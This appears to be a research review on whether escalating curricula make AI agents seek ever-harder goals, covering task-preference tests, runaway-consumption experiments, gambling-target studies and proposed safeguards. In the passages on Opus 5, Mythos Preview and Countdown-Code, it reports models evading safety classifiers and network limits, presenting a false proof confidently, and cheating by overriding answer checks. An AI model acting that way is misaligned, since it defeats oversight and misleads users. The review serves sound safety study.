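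In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, feedback that depended on people's progress made their effort feel more rewarding, but they did not report working harder. *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* found no reliable change in how much students valued physical effort, or in how much effort they chose to put into another task. That study tested regular exposure to effort rather than rewards for it, so it doesn't directly contradict Clay and colleagues, but it makes it less likely that hard practice alone leads people to like effort.

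### Raising the target after success

An older line of research looked at how people set their own targets. Hoppe published the first major study in 1930, and Lewin, Dembo, Festinger and Sears reviewed the field in 1944. In a typical experiment, a person attempts a task, learns their score, and says what score they will aim for next. This target is called the *level of aspiration*.

People usually raise their targets after success and lower them after failure, according to the lecture slides *Level of Aspiration*. The slides add that more able learners set higher targets and that people adjust their own to how their group is doing. Lewin observed that successful people typically set their next goal somewhat, but not too far, above their last result.

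This is partly an escalating drive as defined earlier, because people choose harder targets as they improve without anyone telling them to. But their targets depend on their results. Suppose a darts player always aims for five points more than her last score. If her scores rise from 40 to 60 and then level off, her target rises from 45 to 65 and levels off too. If her scores drop back to 50, her target falls to 55. If she had a drive without limit, her target would keep rising after her scores had levelled off, and a run of failures wouldn't lower it. The simulated agents of Dubey and colleagues differ from both cases because their aspiration level is fixed in advance.

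People with a strong desire to achieve generally choose tasks of medium difficulty over the hardest ones available. Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain in *Motivation* that someone who hopes for pride in success will choose a medium task, which is the most informative about how good they are. The same choice follows if the pride in succeeding is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of success. Expected pride is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is one half. As the person gets better, a task that used to be even odds becomes easy, so the best choice becomes a harder task even though the motive hasn't grown.

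Choosing a very hard task can be a sign that someone fears failure. According to Bargh and colleagues, people who dread the shame of failing choose either easy tasks or difficult ones. Failing at something nearly impossible is presumably less embarrassing than failing at something most people can do.

### Reward for effort and reward for success

Participants in Clay and colleagues' experiments never chose the difficulty of their training tasks, but the training affected what they chose later on a different kind of task. People can therefore come to prefer harder tasks without being rewarded for choosing them.

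People have a sensation of effort that may feel similar across tasks, and Eisenberger's theory depends on it. That similarity could let reward on one task raise the value of difficulty on others. An escalating curriculum does not guarantee that a trained policy will have an equivalent of this sensation.

How rewards are assigned also matters. In the experimental group, harder blocks paid more as long as participants got at least half of their answers right, which they nearly always did. Clay and colleagues think people often avoid effort in daily life because they are rewarded mostly for success and fail more often at hard tasks, so they learn to associate effort with failure. Most escalating curricula also reward success, so this kind of learning would make difficulty less attractive unless the generator kept the success rate steady as the agent improved.

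## Do language models trained on hard tasks choose harder ones?

After training, participants in Clay and colleagues' study could choose freely between easy and hard sums. Developers and researchers now offer language models a similar choice between two tasks, with no reward for either. A model that regularly picked the harder task would meet the first test of an escalating drive, which is whether the agent seeks harder targets.

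### A tournament of tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a large test of this kind. Anthropic develops the Claude language models, and a system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic had a language model write 3,600 tasks, 3,170 of them based on what people actually ask Claude to do, such as coding, writing and analysis. The other 430 covered unusual topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore a subject of its choice.

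In each trial, the model saw two tasks, read that the choice was entirely up to it, and had to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic ran the trials as a 50-round Swiss tournament, a format from chess that pairs entrants with similar records. If every task took part in every round, that makes 90,000 choices per model. Anthropic then gave each task an *Elo rating*, R, a score also borrowed from chess. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that the model picks task A over task B is

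P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A task rated 100 points above another therefore wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 600 points above wins about 97%.

Another language model scored each task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, which ranged from 0 for looking up a one-word answer to 10 for research-level work. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted a task's rating best. The correlation between rating and difficulty appeared to be higher for more capable models, and it was highest for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also the only model whose ratings had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, roughly how much freedom a task gives the model.

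### What the difficulty score may be measuring

Difficulty correlated with novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so a model that preferred novel or complex tasks would also appear to prefer difficult ones. Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

The top-rated tasks fit that reading. In one, a worried owner wants help understanding an old dog's blood test before calling the vet. In another, an employee who has found evidence of misreporting in a drug trial asks for an ethical analysis of whether to blow the whistle. Both tasks have high stakes, but neither looks especially hard on a scale that runs up to research-level work.

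Anthropic also noticed that Mythos Preview liked inventing languages, and varied those tasks. The model liked inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology just as much, but was much less attracted to a version that asked only for a simple vocabulary list, so it seems to prefer complexity and novelty rather than languages in particular. In another pair of tasks, it chose to develop an art experience about the senses of a non-human animal over designing a low-cost water filter, which is presumably hard too. It explained that the art task was captivating, even though the filter was more useful.

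Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview prefers open-ended problems that cross several fields and tends to avoid simple, well-scoped tasks. This is not quite what we would expect an escalating curriculum to produce. The problems in DAPO and the puzzles in Absolute Zero are well-scoped because a program has to check the answers. If training on such problems had made difficulty attractive, the most direct result would be a preference for hard problems with definite answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, leans more toward debugging and mathematical proofs than Mythos Preview does.

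Anthropic repeated the test with five other prompts to see how much the ratings depended on the wording of the question. One asked casually for a choice, without requiring the model to do the task, and another mentioned that other agents would complete whatever it left. The other three asked for the most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful task. The ratings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89, except with the "most helpful" prompt, where the correlation was only 0.48. If the model chose tasks purely for their helpfulness, that correlation should have been much higher, so something else also influences its choices, though not necessarily difficulty.

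Anthropic also measured patterns inside the models that correspond to emotion words. In all four models examined, task preferences correlated with high-arousal patterns (0.35 to 0.43), but their correlation with pleasantness ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of heightened engagement, but not necessarily of positive feeling. Clay and colleagues' experiments left a similar question open.

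### Reported preferences and actual choices

Eleos AI Research, which independently assessed the model's welfare, obtained a result that is hard to reconcile with the tournament. It tested two *snapshots* of Mythos Preview, which are copies saved partway through training. The snapshots were largely consistent in which tasks they reported preferring. Among harmless tasks, however, these reports only weakly predicted which tasks the snapshots would choose. The snapshots tended to report preferring complex and creative tasks, but did not choose these over simple and concrete ones.

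One possible explanation is that the preference developed later in training, since Anthropic normally tests the final version. The harmful tasks in the tournament may also matter, because models rank them near the bottom however the question is worded, which makes different rankings look more alike. If a tenth of the tasks were harmful and sat three standard deviations below the rest in two rankings, the overall correlation would be about 0.45 even if the rankings were completely unrelated among the harmless tasks. So the prompts could agree closely in the tournament but less closely on the ordinary tasks that Eleos examined.

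Eleos also asked the model to write cheerful corporate prose, which it did without protest. When testers added that the user didn't care whether the work got done, the model declined many of these tasks, although it still did other mundane ones. A similar test for difficulty could offer a model hard problems that nobody needs solved. If the model still chose them over easy ones, its choice would be harder to explain as an attempt to be useful.

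### Changing only the difficulty

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, describes a better-controlled test. Anthropic wrote families of tasks in which one property, such as difficulty, changed while the rest of the request stayed the same. It then compared each version with a fixed set of reference tasks. The *preference slope* is the average change in a task's win rate per unit of difficulty. If a version at difficulty 2 won 40% of its comparisons and a version at difficulty 6 won 60%, the slope would be 5 percentage points per unit.

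Anthropic's models seem to favour harder versions of a task over very easy ones. The preference persisted in the newer model, Mythos 5, which had the steepest difficulty slope of any model tested, marginally above Mythos Preview. The mix of harmful and harmless tasks can't explain the preference, because the test varied difficulty within each family of tasks.

For every model, however, the win rate rose with difficulty at first and then fell for the hardest tasks. People with a strong desire to achieve show a similar pattern. A single slope doesn't show this fall, so a steeper slope doesn't mean that a model prefers the hardest tasks.

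In Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the property without such a peak was *generativity*, the degree to which a task calls for inventing something instead of retrieving information. Win rates kept rising with generativity to the top of Anthropic's scale. An open-ended appetite for invention is different from an appetite for difficulty, though it might also deserve watching. One of Mythos 5's top-rated tasks involved inventing a villain's speech for a computer game, which can be highly generative without being especially hard.

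The top-rated tasks also vary by model. Claude Opus 4.7's include hard debugging and proofs, and Opus 4.8's include rigorous mathematics, which is closer to what a curriculum of checkable problems might encourage. Mythos 5's list mixes creative writing with fixing technical problems before a deadline. One of its favourites is fixing a web developer's broken pop-up window the evening before a client demonstration, a task whose appeal may come more from urgency than difficulty.

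A different test of Mythos 5 shows that an apparent preference can depend on another aim. Anthropic asked the model to choose between improvements to its own circumstances and improvements to its helpfulness. It chose input into its own deployment 74% of the time. When Anthropic excluded every response in which the model reasoned about how such changes would benefit users, the figure fell to 7%. Applying the same filter to choices between easy and hard tasks would show how often models pick the hard one because they expect their help to matter more.

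### Avoiding tedium

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers and had them carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each trial offered two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, inventing joke meanings for acronyms, and composing metaphors). Each model made 900 choices.

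The measure of *tedium aversion* is

Δ = P(chooses shorter, tedious task) − P(chooses shorter, creative task)

with both probabilities averaged over the same range of output lengths. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 55% for creative ones would have Δ = 0.25. So would a model that did so 60% and 35% of the time, although only the second would usually choose the longer creative task.

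More capable models tended to have a larger Δ. The correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason in writing before answering, and 0.58 among nine that don't (not statistically significant, *p* = 0.10). Among the reasoning models, the more capable ones chose both shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. Among the others, the trend came mainly from the tedious tasks. Across all 20 models, capability had almost no correlation with choices about creative tasks (−0.03), because the trends in the two groups were opposite. The evidence that more capable models choose longer creative tasks therefore comes from only nine reasoning models.

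Avoiding tedium is different from seeking difficulty. Converting 160 temperatures takes the same skill as converting 80, so a model that picks the shorter list is choosing less repetition, not a harder problem. Similarly, a model that chooses to write 32 metaphors instead of 16 is choosing more work of about the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens (the units of text a model produces), and acknowledge that effort may involve more than this.

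A test that separated a preference for difficulty from an aversion to tedium would need some tasks that are hard and tedious, and others that are easy and interesting. For example, a tester could offer a choice between checking a very long calculation for a subtle error and inventing joke meanings for acronyms. A model that avoids tedium would choose the acronyms, while one that seeks difficulty would choose the calculation. A choice between a fascinating research problem and a dull list can't separate the two, because a model with either disposition would choose the research problem.

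The other experiments by Wang and colleagues provide even less evidence about difficulty. In one, models chose between questions based on posts from the website Quora. They usually preferred questions that the researchers had constructed to elicit the kind of text models write when given a free choice. All 20 models tended to avoid questions asking for ethical judgments, although ethical dilemmas had been among Mythos Preview's top-rated tasks in Anthropic's tournament. This contrast suggests that details such as the stakes and the wording can matter more than the general type of task. The experiment could reveal little about a preference for difficulty, since a language model labelled less than 1% of the questions in the source collection as requiring high effort.

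In another experiment, the models chose between realistic work assignments and generally preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate and retail. Some choices also depended heavily on which assignment came first. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first one by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues corrected for this bias when they calculated preferences, but a single choice can still depend heavily on something other than the task.

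### From a hard choice to harder goals

Even a reliable preference for hard tasks would not show that a model's targets escalate. A model that keeps choosing tasks at difficulty 7, whether or not it has just succeeded, prefers a fixed level. A model with an escalating drive would move to 8 after mastering 7, and then on to 9. Anthropic's paired choices don't test for this, because they don't measure how success on one task changes the next choice. The Swiss tournament did match winning tasks against other winners, but Anthropic's procedure determined those pairings, much as a curriculum generator's rule determines which tasks come next.

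A sequence in which the model sets its own goals would be more informative. Wang and colleagues came close when they gave each model 20 sessions of "free time" with a command line, web search and a tool for opening web pages. The model could do anything it liked for up to ten turns, or stop early.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often made mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set or versions of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce changing patterns. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more turns and more tools (correlations of 0.66 and 0.65 with the capability index) and covered more topics per session. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models seek out some tasks and invest more effort in them.

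This greater activity could partly reflect skill, because weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early. More activity also doesn't mean harder goals, since a model could use all ten turns to read equally easy articles. The pictures that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made are familiar programming exercises, so choosing them suggests an interest in mathematics or graphics more than an attempt to test their limits.

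These sessions could support a better test, because another language model summarized each one turn by turn, including the stated goals, the actions and their outcomes. Someone who didn't know where each goal came in the session could rate its difficulty, and a researcher could then check whether goals became harder after successes. However, ten turns leave little room for difficulty to rise far. The wording of the prompt may also suggest relaxation, and people given free time don't usually look for the hardest work they can find.

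The same models showed little sign of ambition when they only wrote, without tools. Each model produced 20 texts on subjects of its choice, and a language model labelled 84% of the 400 texts "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. More capable models tended to write longer texts, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. More rarely, it tried to access a service illegitimately. Together, these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and they were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. This behavior fits an agent that pursues assigned goals too forcefully better than one that invents larger goals. But a search for misconduct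 could easily miss a model that adds unnecessary challenges to its work without breaking any rules. Mythos Preview also persisted through hundreds of failed attempts at some tasks, but it had not yet met the goals it was pursuing.

### Where the preference could come from

Anthropic describes the sources of Mythos Preview's training text and the aim of its later training, but not how the difficulty of its training tasks changed. A model that prefers hard tasks may not have learned this preference from an escalating curriculum. The models in these studies differ in many ways, and none of the studies compares the same model trained with and without such a curriculum.

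The preference may instead come from text. Language models first learn to predict a huge amount of writing, much of it by people who praise a good challenge and complain about boring work. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain tedium aversion, because developers want models that will do tedious work. But a model could have acquired the aversion from human writing before developers began rewarding it for useful work. To check this, researchers would need to compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version trained only to predict text. Wang and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison among their limitations.

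Training text can change which tasks a model chooses. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of documents and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B to predict each set. All four sets were based on the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI, but each gave the users different motives, from helping others to exploiting them.

The models later chose between paired tasks that would benefit different parties. The original model preferred helping the user over helping a third party, with a score of 1.57. In the copy trained on documents about exploitative users, the score fell to 0.15, although this training did not reward choosing one task over another. The pattern was less clear in a second model, and the experiment did not vary difficulty. Still, documents that described AI systems as enjoying hard problems might similarly make a model choose hard problems more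 often.

Another explanation is *character training*, which teaches a model to display particular values. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing the character it wants Claude to have, and uses it at various stages of training. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's behaviour and self-reports closely reflected part of this document, and the model listed curiosity among its central values. A model trained to be curious might well prefer new and complex problems to routine ones, even if all its training tasks had been equally hard.

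When Mythos Preview expressed uncertainty about its own experience, Anthropic estimated which training examples had most influenced the response, and often found examples about the model's character. Researchers could use the same method on the model's explanations for choosing hard tasks. The case for a curriculum effect would be stronger if the most influential examples were successful solutions to hard problems than if they were about curiosity.

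Capability alone could also produce the observed trend. Suppose a model chooses the task with the greatest expected benefit, and a successful answer is worth 1 on an easy task, 3 on a hard one and 5 on a research-level one.

| | Easy task (worth 1) | Hard task (worth 3) | Research-level task (worth 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model: chance of success | 95% | 25% | 2% |
| Weaker model: expected benefit | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
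| Stronger model: chance of success | 99% | 60% | 10% |
| Stronger model: expected benefit | 0.99 | 1.80 | 0.50 |

The weaker model chooses the easy task and the stronger one chooses the hard task, although both value success in the same way. The stronger model also avoids the research-level task, just as Anthropic's models tended to avoid the hardest versions. If this explanation is right, the preferred difficulty should rise as models improve, but models should show no preference between an easy and a hard task with the same chance of success and the same benefit.

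Comparing snapshots from a single training run could narrow the possibilities. For Mythos 5, Anthropic interviewed the base model and three later snapshots about how they wanted to be treated. Some requests became stronger during training. The first later snapshot treated changes to its honest reports about itself as a concern to weigh against others, while the last called such changes a "red line" in seven of ten interviews.

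Offering the same snapshots choices between easy and hard tasks would show when a preference for difficulty appeared. If the base model already had it, the most likely source would be the text it was trained on. But the base model's interview answers were often incoherent, so its choices might be hard to interpret. If the preference appeared only later, it could have come from character training or from practice on increasingly hard tasks. To tell which, Anthropic would also need snapshots from immediately before and after that practice.

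## Do trained agents stop when the goal is met?

A model's choice between an easy task and a hard one doesn't show what it will do once it has finished. Reports of AI systems that "don't stop" mix three kinds of behaviour. For example, the ant is *persisting after failure* if it keeps pushing toward the target when a wall blocks its path, *overshooting* if it reaches the target and keeps walking, and *raising its target* if it reaches the target and then picks a farther one.

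An agent can't be satiated by a goal it hasn't met, so persistence towards an unmet goal has no bearing on satiation. Overshooting a goal does have a bearing, as with the mouse that went on collecting keys it couldn't use. But overshooting is not escalation, which requires the agent to raise the target itself. An ant that walks a metre past every target only has trouble stopping, since its targets don't grow.

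### Hundreds of failed attempts

Anthropic describes two cases of persistence in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts. It tried to get results out through file names, network ports and internet address lookups, and wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment. Toward the end, it repeatedly drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

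The model tried increasingly exotic workarounds, but it was trying to answer the same simple question throughout. The case would be evidence about satiation only if the tool had started working and the model had continued after getting its answer.

In the other case, a user asked for a proof of an inequality that can't be proved. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway, and it kept trying after writing that it was giving up. It then lowered its target by setting the free variables to zero, which left only a trivial special case, and went over this version 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

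Such persistence can still be a safety problem. The internal pattern for the word "desperate" grew stronger as the model kept failing, and Anthropic sometimes saw such patterns strengthen before the model cheated on a task.

An agent that keeps retrying is often just stuck. In *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on large computational-biology tasks, repetitive retry loops were about 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as in all attempts, and none occurred in the 65 highest-scoring ones. Stopping too early was also about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group.

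### Agents that earn reward by staying

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes what agents do after reaching a goal when they have been trained on an adaptive curriculum, in which the tasks change in response to the agents' performance. The agents are trained in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players.

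A goal in XLand consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of conditions. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else see its opponent. Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward at each time step is

r = max over the options of (min over the conditions in that option)

The reward is therefore 1 whenever at least one option is fully met. Meeting two options at once still earns 1, so the agent gets no extra reward for doing more than the goal requires.

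An XLand episode always lasts 900 steps. Ignoring discounting, an agent that meets its goal at step 101 and keeps it met earns 800. If it stops meeting the goal for 200 of those steps, it earns 600. XLand agents therefore get plenty of training in what to do after meeting a goal, unlike the ant, whose episodes ended on arrival. But they don't observe the reward, so they have to judge from what they see whether they have met the goal.

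In one test, an agent earns reward as long as it is the only player on top of a hill. Once the agents reach the top, they stay there and push the other player away. In another, the agent must keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The most trained agent often traps the sphere between its body and a wall, then earns reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

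In one puzzle, the agent has to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. It keeps rearranging the cubes until, about 50 seconds in, it finds by chance an arrangement that works. It then looks the cubes over and stops moving them, even though its internal activity doesn't yet match the pattern that Stooke and colleagues call "content", which they had seen when agents reached their goals in other tasks.

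Activity after the goal is met can help an agent keep meeting it, so it isn't always overshooting. In hide and seek, the seeker earns reward while it can see the other player. A less trained agent stops as soon as it sees the other player, and doesn't anticipate when that player is about to move out of sight. The most trained agent keeps following until it is right next to the other player. This is more than the goal requires at that moment, but the agent rarely loses sight of the other player afterwards.

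These observations count against a strong drive to keep going, at least in these agents. A weak drive could easily go unnoticed, because an agent loses reward at every step it spends away from the hill. The agents also had no way to set themselves a new goal. Stooke and colleagues describe typical behaviour but don't count how often agents stayed. An episode in which agents lost no reward by leaving would be a better test.

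### One target, then two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether language models can stop when more would be harmful. The February 2026 revision covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models now well behind the best. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task.

In the simplest task, the model has to keep one variable near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each step it reads the current level and replies with the number of units it will consume. The level then changes as follows:

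new distance from target = old distance + units consumed + random change

The random change is usually a few units up or down. The model can't consume a negative amount, so when the level is too high, the right reply is 0. Deviations within a narrow band around the target don't reduce the reward, but larger ones in either direction do. The model has to keep monitoring the level, but if it keeps consuming when the level is already above the target, it isn't serving the goal.

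Both models largely succeeded at this task. They had no trouble replying 0 and waiting, and their rare failures never ran out of control.

The next task has two such variables, which don't affect each other. Both models often drove one variable far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both well for about 40 steps. It then kept consuming the second resource when the level was already too high, and ended 227 units above a target of 100. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, the first variable was never more than nine units from its target, so the model was still regulating one variable while it consumed too much of the other.

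Another run ended 10,978 units above the target. From step 31, the model mostly increased its consumption by five units each time, from 15 to 325. In a third run, the model mostly waited while a surplus fell from 48 units to 31. It then began consuming five units at a time and finished 131 units above the target. All three examples come from GPT-4o mini, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose report runaway consumption in both models.

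They don't report failure rates, because they aimed to illustrate kinds of failure, but their annotated data allow a rough estimate. The files contain only runs with failures, and the third example is on the ninth sheet of its file. If each file covers one model and one task, at least nine of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two variables went wrong in some way. Some of those failures may have been milder than runaway consumption.

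*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an accompanying post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs across the tasks succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. The task itself makes recovery difficult, because once a level is 200 units too high, random changes of a few units are unlikely to bring it back within 100 steps, even if the model stops consuming.

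Two other tasks have no target to overshoot. In one, the model divides up to ten units per step between two goals, and each unit earns less as that goal's total grows. The best strategy is to keep the totals balanced. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, but by step 11 it was giving all ten units to the first goal. It was still doing so at the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. If the value of another unit is inversely proportional to the total so far, a unit for the second goal would by then have earned about seven times as much as one for the first.

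This is a drift toward maximizing one measure, but it isn't a failure to stop at enough, because more of either resource always earns something. Telling the models that balancing the two goals was beneficial improved their performance, though some runs still went wrong.

In the remaining task, the model harvests a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, though Pihlakas and colleagues note that it never used up the stock. GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run it began harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation and was still doing so at the end, when the stock was at its maximum of 20.

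### Copied numbers or a drive for more?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble those of a "runaway optimiser", a system that maximizes one quantity at the expense of everything else. They also suggest that the models may have copied their own earlier replies. Language models learn to continue text, and after 50 steps the text they are continuing contains a long list of their previous numbers.

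The printed runs fit this explanation well. In the run with the largest surplus, the amounts go up in fives. In the run that ended 227 units over, they fall by one at a time near the end, from 10 to 4. A model that was responding to the surplus should have gone straight to 0, although this might have been a slow correction. In one run where GPT-4o mini divided ten units between two goals, it began with 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, then repeated 0–10 to the end. The harvest of 2, 3 and 4 in rotation is also repetitive, and a model with a general drive for more would have taken more.

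*BioBlue* proposes this kind of repetition as its main hypothesis in a later version of its abstract, which also calls it an open question why the failures occur only with several objectives. The models built up a list of earlier replies in the single-variable task too, yet they stayed near the target. A second variable may give the model more of a pattern to copy. In the run with the largest surplus, GPT-4o mini often alternated between feeding the two variables before the steady climb, so it may have kept alternating after the second variable had reached its target.

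Copying also doesn't explain the first few increases, which must happen before the model has a pattern to continue. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may encourage this, since consumption itself earns some reward. That reward could lead a model to go slightly over the target, but it is a much less plausible reason for ending up at 110 times the target, because the other part of the reward falls as the surplus grows.

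Another suggestion is that training has taught models to add up separate objectives as if they were interchangeable. If every unit counts equally, a 5–5 split and a 10–0 split have the same total. This could explain why the models didn't return to balance in the task with two unlimited goals. But it doesn't explain why they pushed a variable past its target, since overshooting lowers the total reward too.

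The simplified format may have made the models perform worse, because they answered with bare numbers and could not work out in writing whether a level was already too high. Models that reason before answering might do better, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that long reasoning could itself become repetitive.

Deleting the history would be an easy test of the copying explanation. The models don't need it, because each step shows the current levels, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose included it mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use long contexts. If GPT-4o mini stayed near both targets when it saw only the current levels, its earlier replies would be the likely cause of the overshooting. If it still overshot, a bias toward consuming more would be more plausible.

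The environment set the target at 100, and the model never proposed another. Even the amounts that rose by fives don't show that the model raised its target, because it would consume more whether it was aiming for ever higher levels or only continuing a series.

### When a model moves its own target

Agents sometimes appear to replace the target with a stricter one. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models tune physics simulations until the results are accurate enough, and the instructions warn that every attempt adds to the cost. Experts who examined the logs found cases where a model met the accuracy requirement early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", which they classified as a misunderstanding of the instructions. They also found models that stopped before looking for a lower-cost solution, so the models seem to have trouble judging when a result is good enough.

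Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, directly measured how often models raise their own targets. Six models started with $100 each. In each round, a model could leave or choose one of three gambles. Every gamble lost money on average, so the best choice was to leave at once.

When prompts told models to set their own target and follow it, the models raised their targets during play in 48–50% of games, compared with 11–17% without that instruction. The rate with the instruction ranged from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 67% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Counting only goals the models stated outright, the rates were 25–37% with the instruction and about zero without it. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a model can't raise a target it hasn't stated.

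This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an escalating drive, but the rate combines two situations. Suppose a model starts with $100 and sets a target of $150. If it reaches $150 and then aims for $200, it has raised its target after success. If it falls to $60 and then aims for $200 to make up for its losses, it has also raised its target, but this is a form of persistence after failure.

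Other results from Lee and colleagues suggest that losses play a large part. In a slot-machine game, the reasoning that most consistently accompanied risky play was the need to recover losses. When Llama 3.1 8B had to keep a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2–5% of games. When it could choose a new stake each round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom to choose again after a loss. A researcher could test whether success also raises targets by separately counting the increases that came after the model had reached its previous target.

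Pihlakas and colleagues suspect in their post that the gambling results also come partly from models continuing past patterns. Lee and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing models an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. This increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, so imitating an example explains little of the effect. A model might still be more inclined to continue its own earlier bets than to copy someone else's.

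### Agents with and without an escalating curriculum

None of these studies tested whether agents stop less readily because their training tasks became harder. Lee and colleagues, like Pihlakas and Kuriakose, tested models that were already trained and varied the tasks they gave them. Their results can show that a model overshoots or raises its target, but not whether a training curriculum caused it.

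Stooke and colleagues came closer by training agents in successive generations, each building on the last, and comparing the fourth with the fifth. Both stayed on the hill after reaching the top, so an extra generation of adaptive training didn't noticeably weaken this behaviour. But both generations had trained on adaptive tasks, and the fifth was also more skilled.

The researchers also trained agents without the adaptive choice of tasks, which reduced performance by about 65%. They compared only the agents' scores. Testing those agents on the same hill would have shown whether the curriculum affects what an agent does after reaching its goal, provided the weaker agents could get to the top.

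## What could keep the learned goals bounded?

No experiment has yet shown that an escalating curriculum produces an escalating drive, but designers can still take precautions. They can limit the goal space, the reward or the learned goal, but limiting one doesn't automatically limit the others. The ant's goal space is a square ten metres across, and its reward never exceeds 1 per episode. An ant that had learned to "keep walking away from the start" could stay within both limits throughout training, even though its learned goal had no limit.

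Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a learned motivation as a pattern that makes an agent favour actions it expects to lead to some outcome X. Training strengthens the pattern when those actions earn reward. We can't infer from a ceiling on the reward how much X the agent will pursue.

### Leave the goal-setter out of the deployed system

If the curriculum generator has its own weights, developers can delete it after training and deploy only the agent, which was never rewarded for proposing hard tasks. This limits the learned goal indirectly, by removing one way the policy could acquire a preference for difficulty.

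Goal GAN and AMIGo already use separate networks to propose goals and pursue them. Absolute Zero uses the same weights to propose puzzles and solve them, but separating the roles might not reduce performance much. When Zhao and colleagues let the model learn only from solving, its average score fell by 1.4 points.

When two roles must share weights, different prompts may keep them partly separate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes language models that could either solve a number puzzle or cheat by overriding the function that checks the answer. During training, the prompt described this loophole, and the models used it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers deleted that passage, two models almost completely stopped cheating. A model might similarly favour hard puzzles only when a prompt asks it to propose some. But a specific way of cheating is probably easier to tie to a prompt than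 a general preference, and a user's request for "a more challenging next step" may resemble the proposer's prompt.

Deleting the generator does not remove preferences that the policy learned from the tasks themselves, such as a preference for whatever visible feature the hard tasks shared. The safeguard also fails if developers later let the policy plan its own subtasks, because the policy is then setting goals again, in a role that its training may never have covered.

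### Keep credit inside the episode

Here the designer limits how long after an action a reward can still count toward training it. The learning rule uses only reward from the current episode, and the program clears the agent's memory between episodes. If developers choose among several trained agents, they compare them on a fixed set of tasks, so that no agent gains from having arranged an easier curriculum for itself.

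This is weak protection against an escalating drive in particular, because an agent that considered later episodes would usually have reason to keep its tasks easy. The main benefit is keeping the agent's incentives as the designer wrote them.

A small programming choice can undo this. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with three artificial needs, each a number from 0 to 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. The agent earns reward when the sum of the squared needs falls. The program calculates the last reward of an episode before resetting the needs. If it did so after the reset, the sum for an agent that had let all three needs climb to 1 would drop from 3 to 0.75, and the agent would earn 2.25 for neglecting them. The program also treats the time limit as a true ending, so the learning rule doesn't add an estimate of later reward.

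Ordinary learning algorithms passed the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues, which is the best evidence that limiting credit to a single episode works as a safeguard. The safeguard failed under population-based training, and context swapping restored it only in the simplest environments. Even when credit stays within the episode, the agent can learn a goal that extends beyond it.

### Train on episodes in which escalating loses reward

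The ant never learns what to do after reaching its target, because every episode ends there. A designer could fill that gap with three kinds of episode. Some could start with the ant already on its target and subtract reward for each time step it spends elsewhere. Others could give the same reward for reaching a near point or a far one. A third kind could give the ant a "finished" action that earns reward only if the ant has met the goal and stopped.

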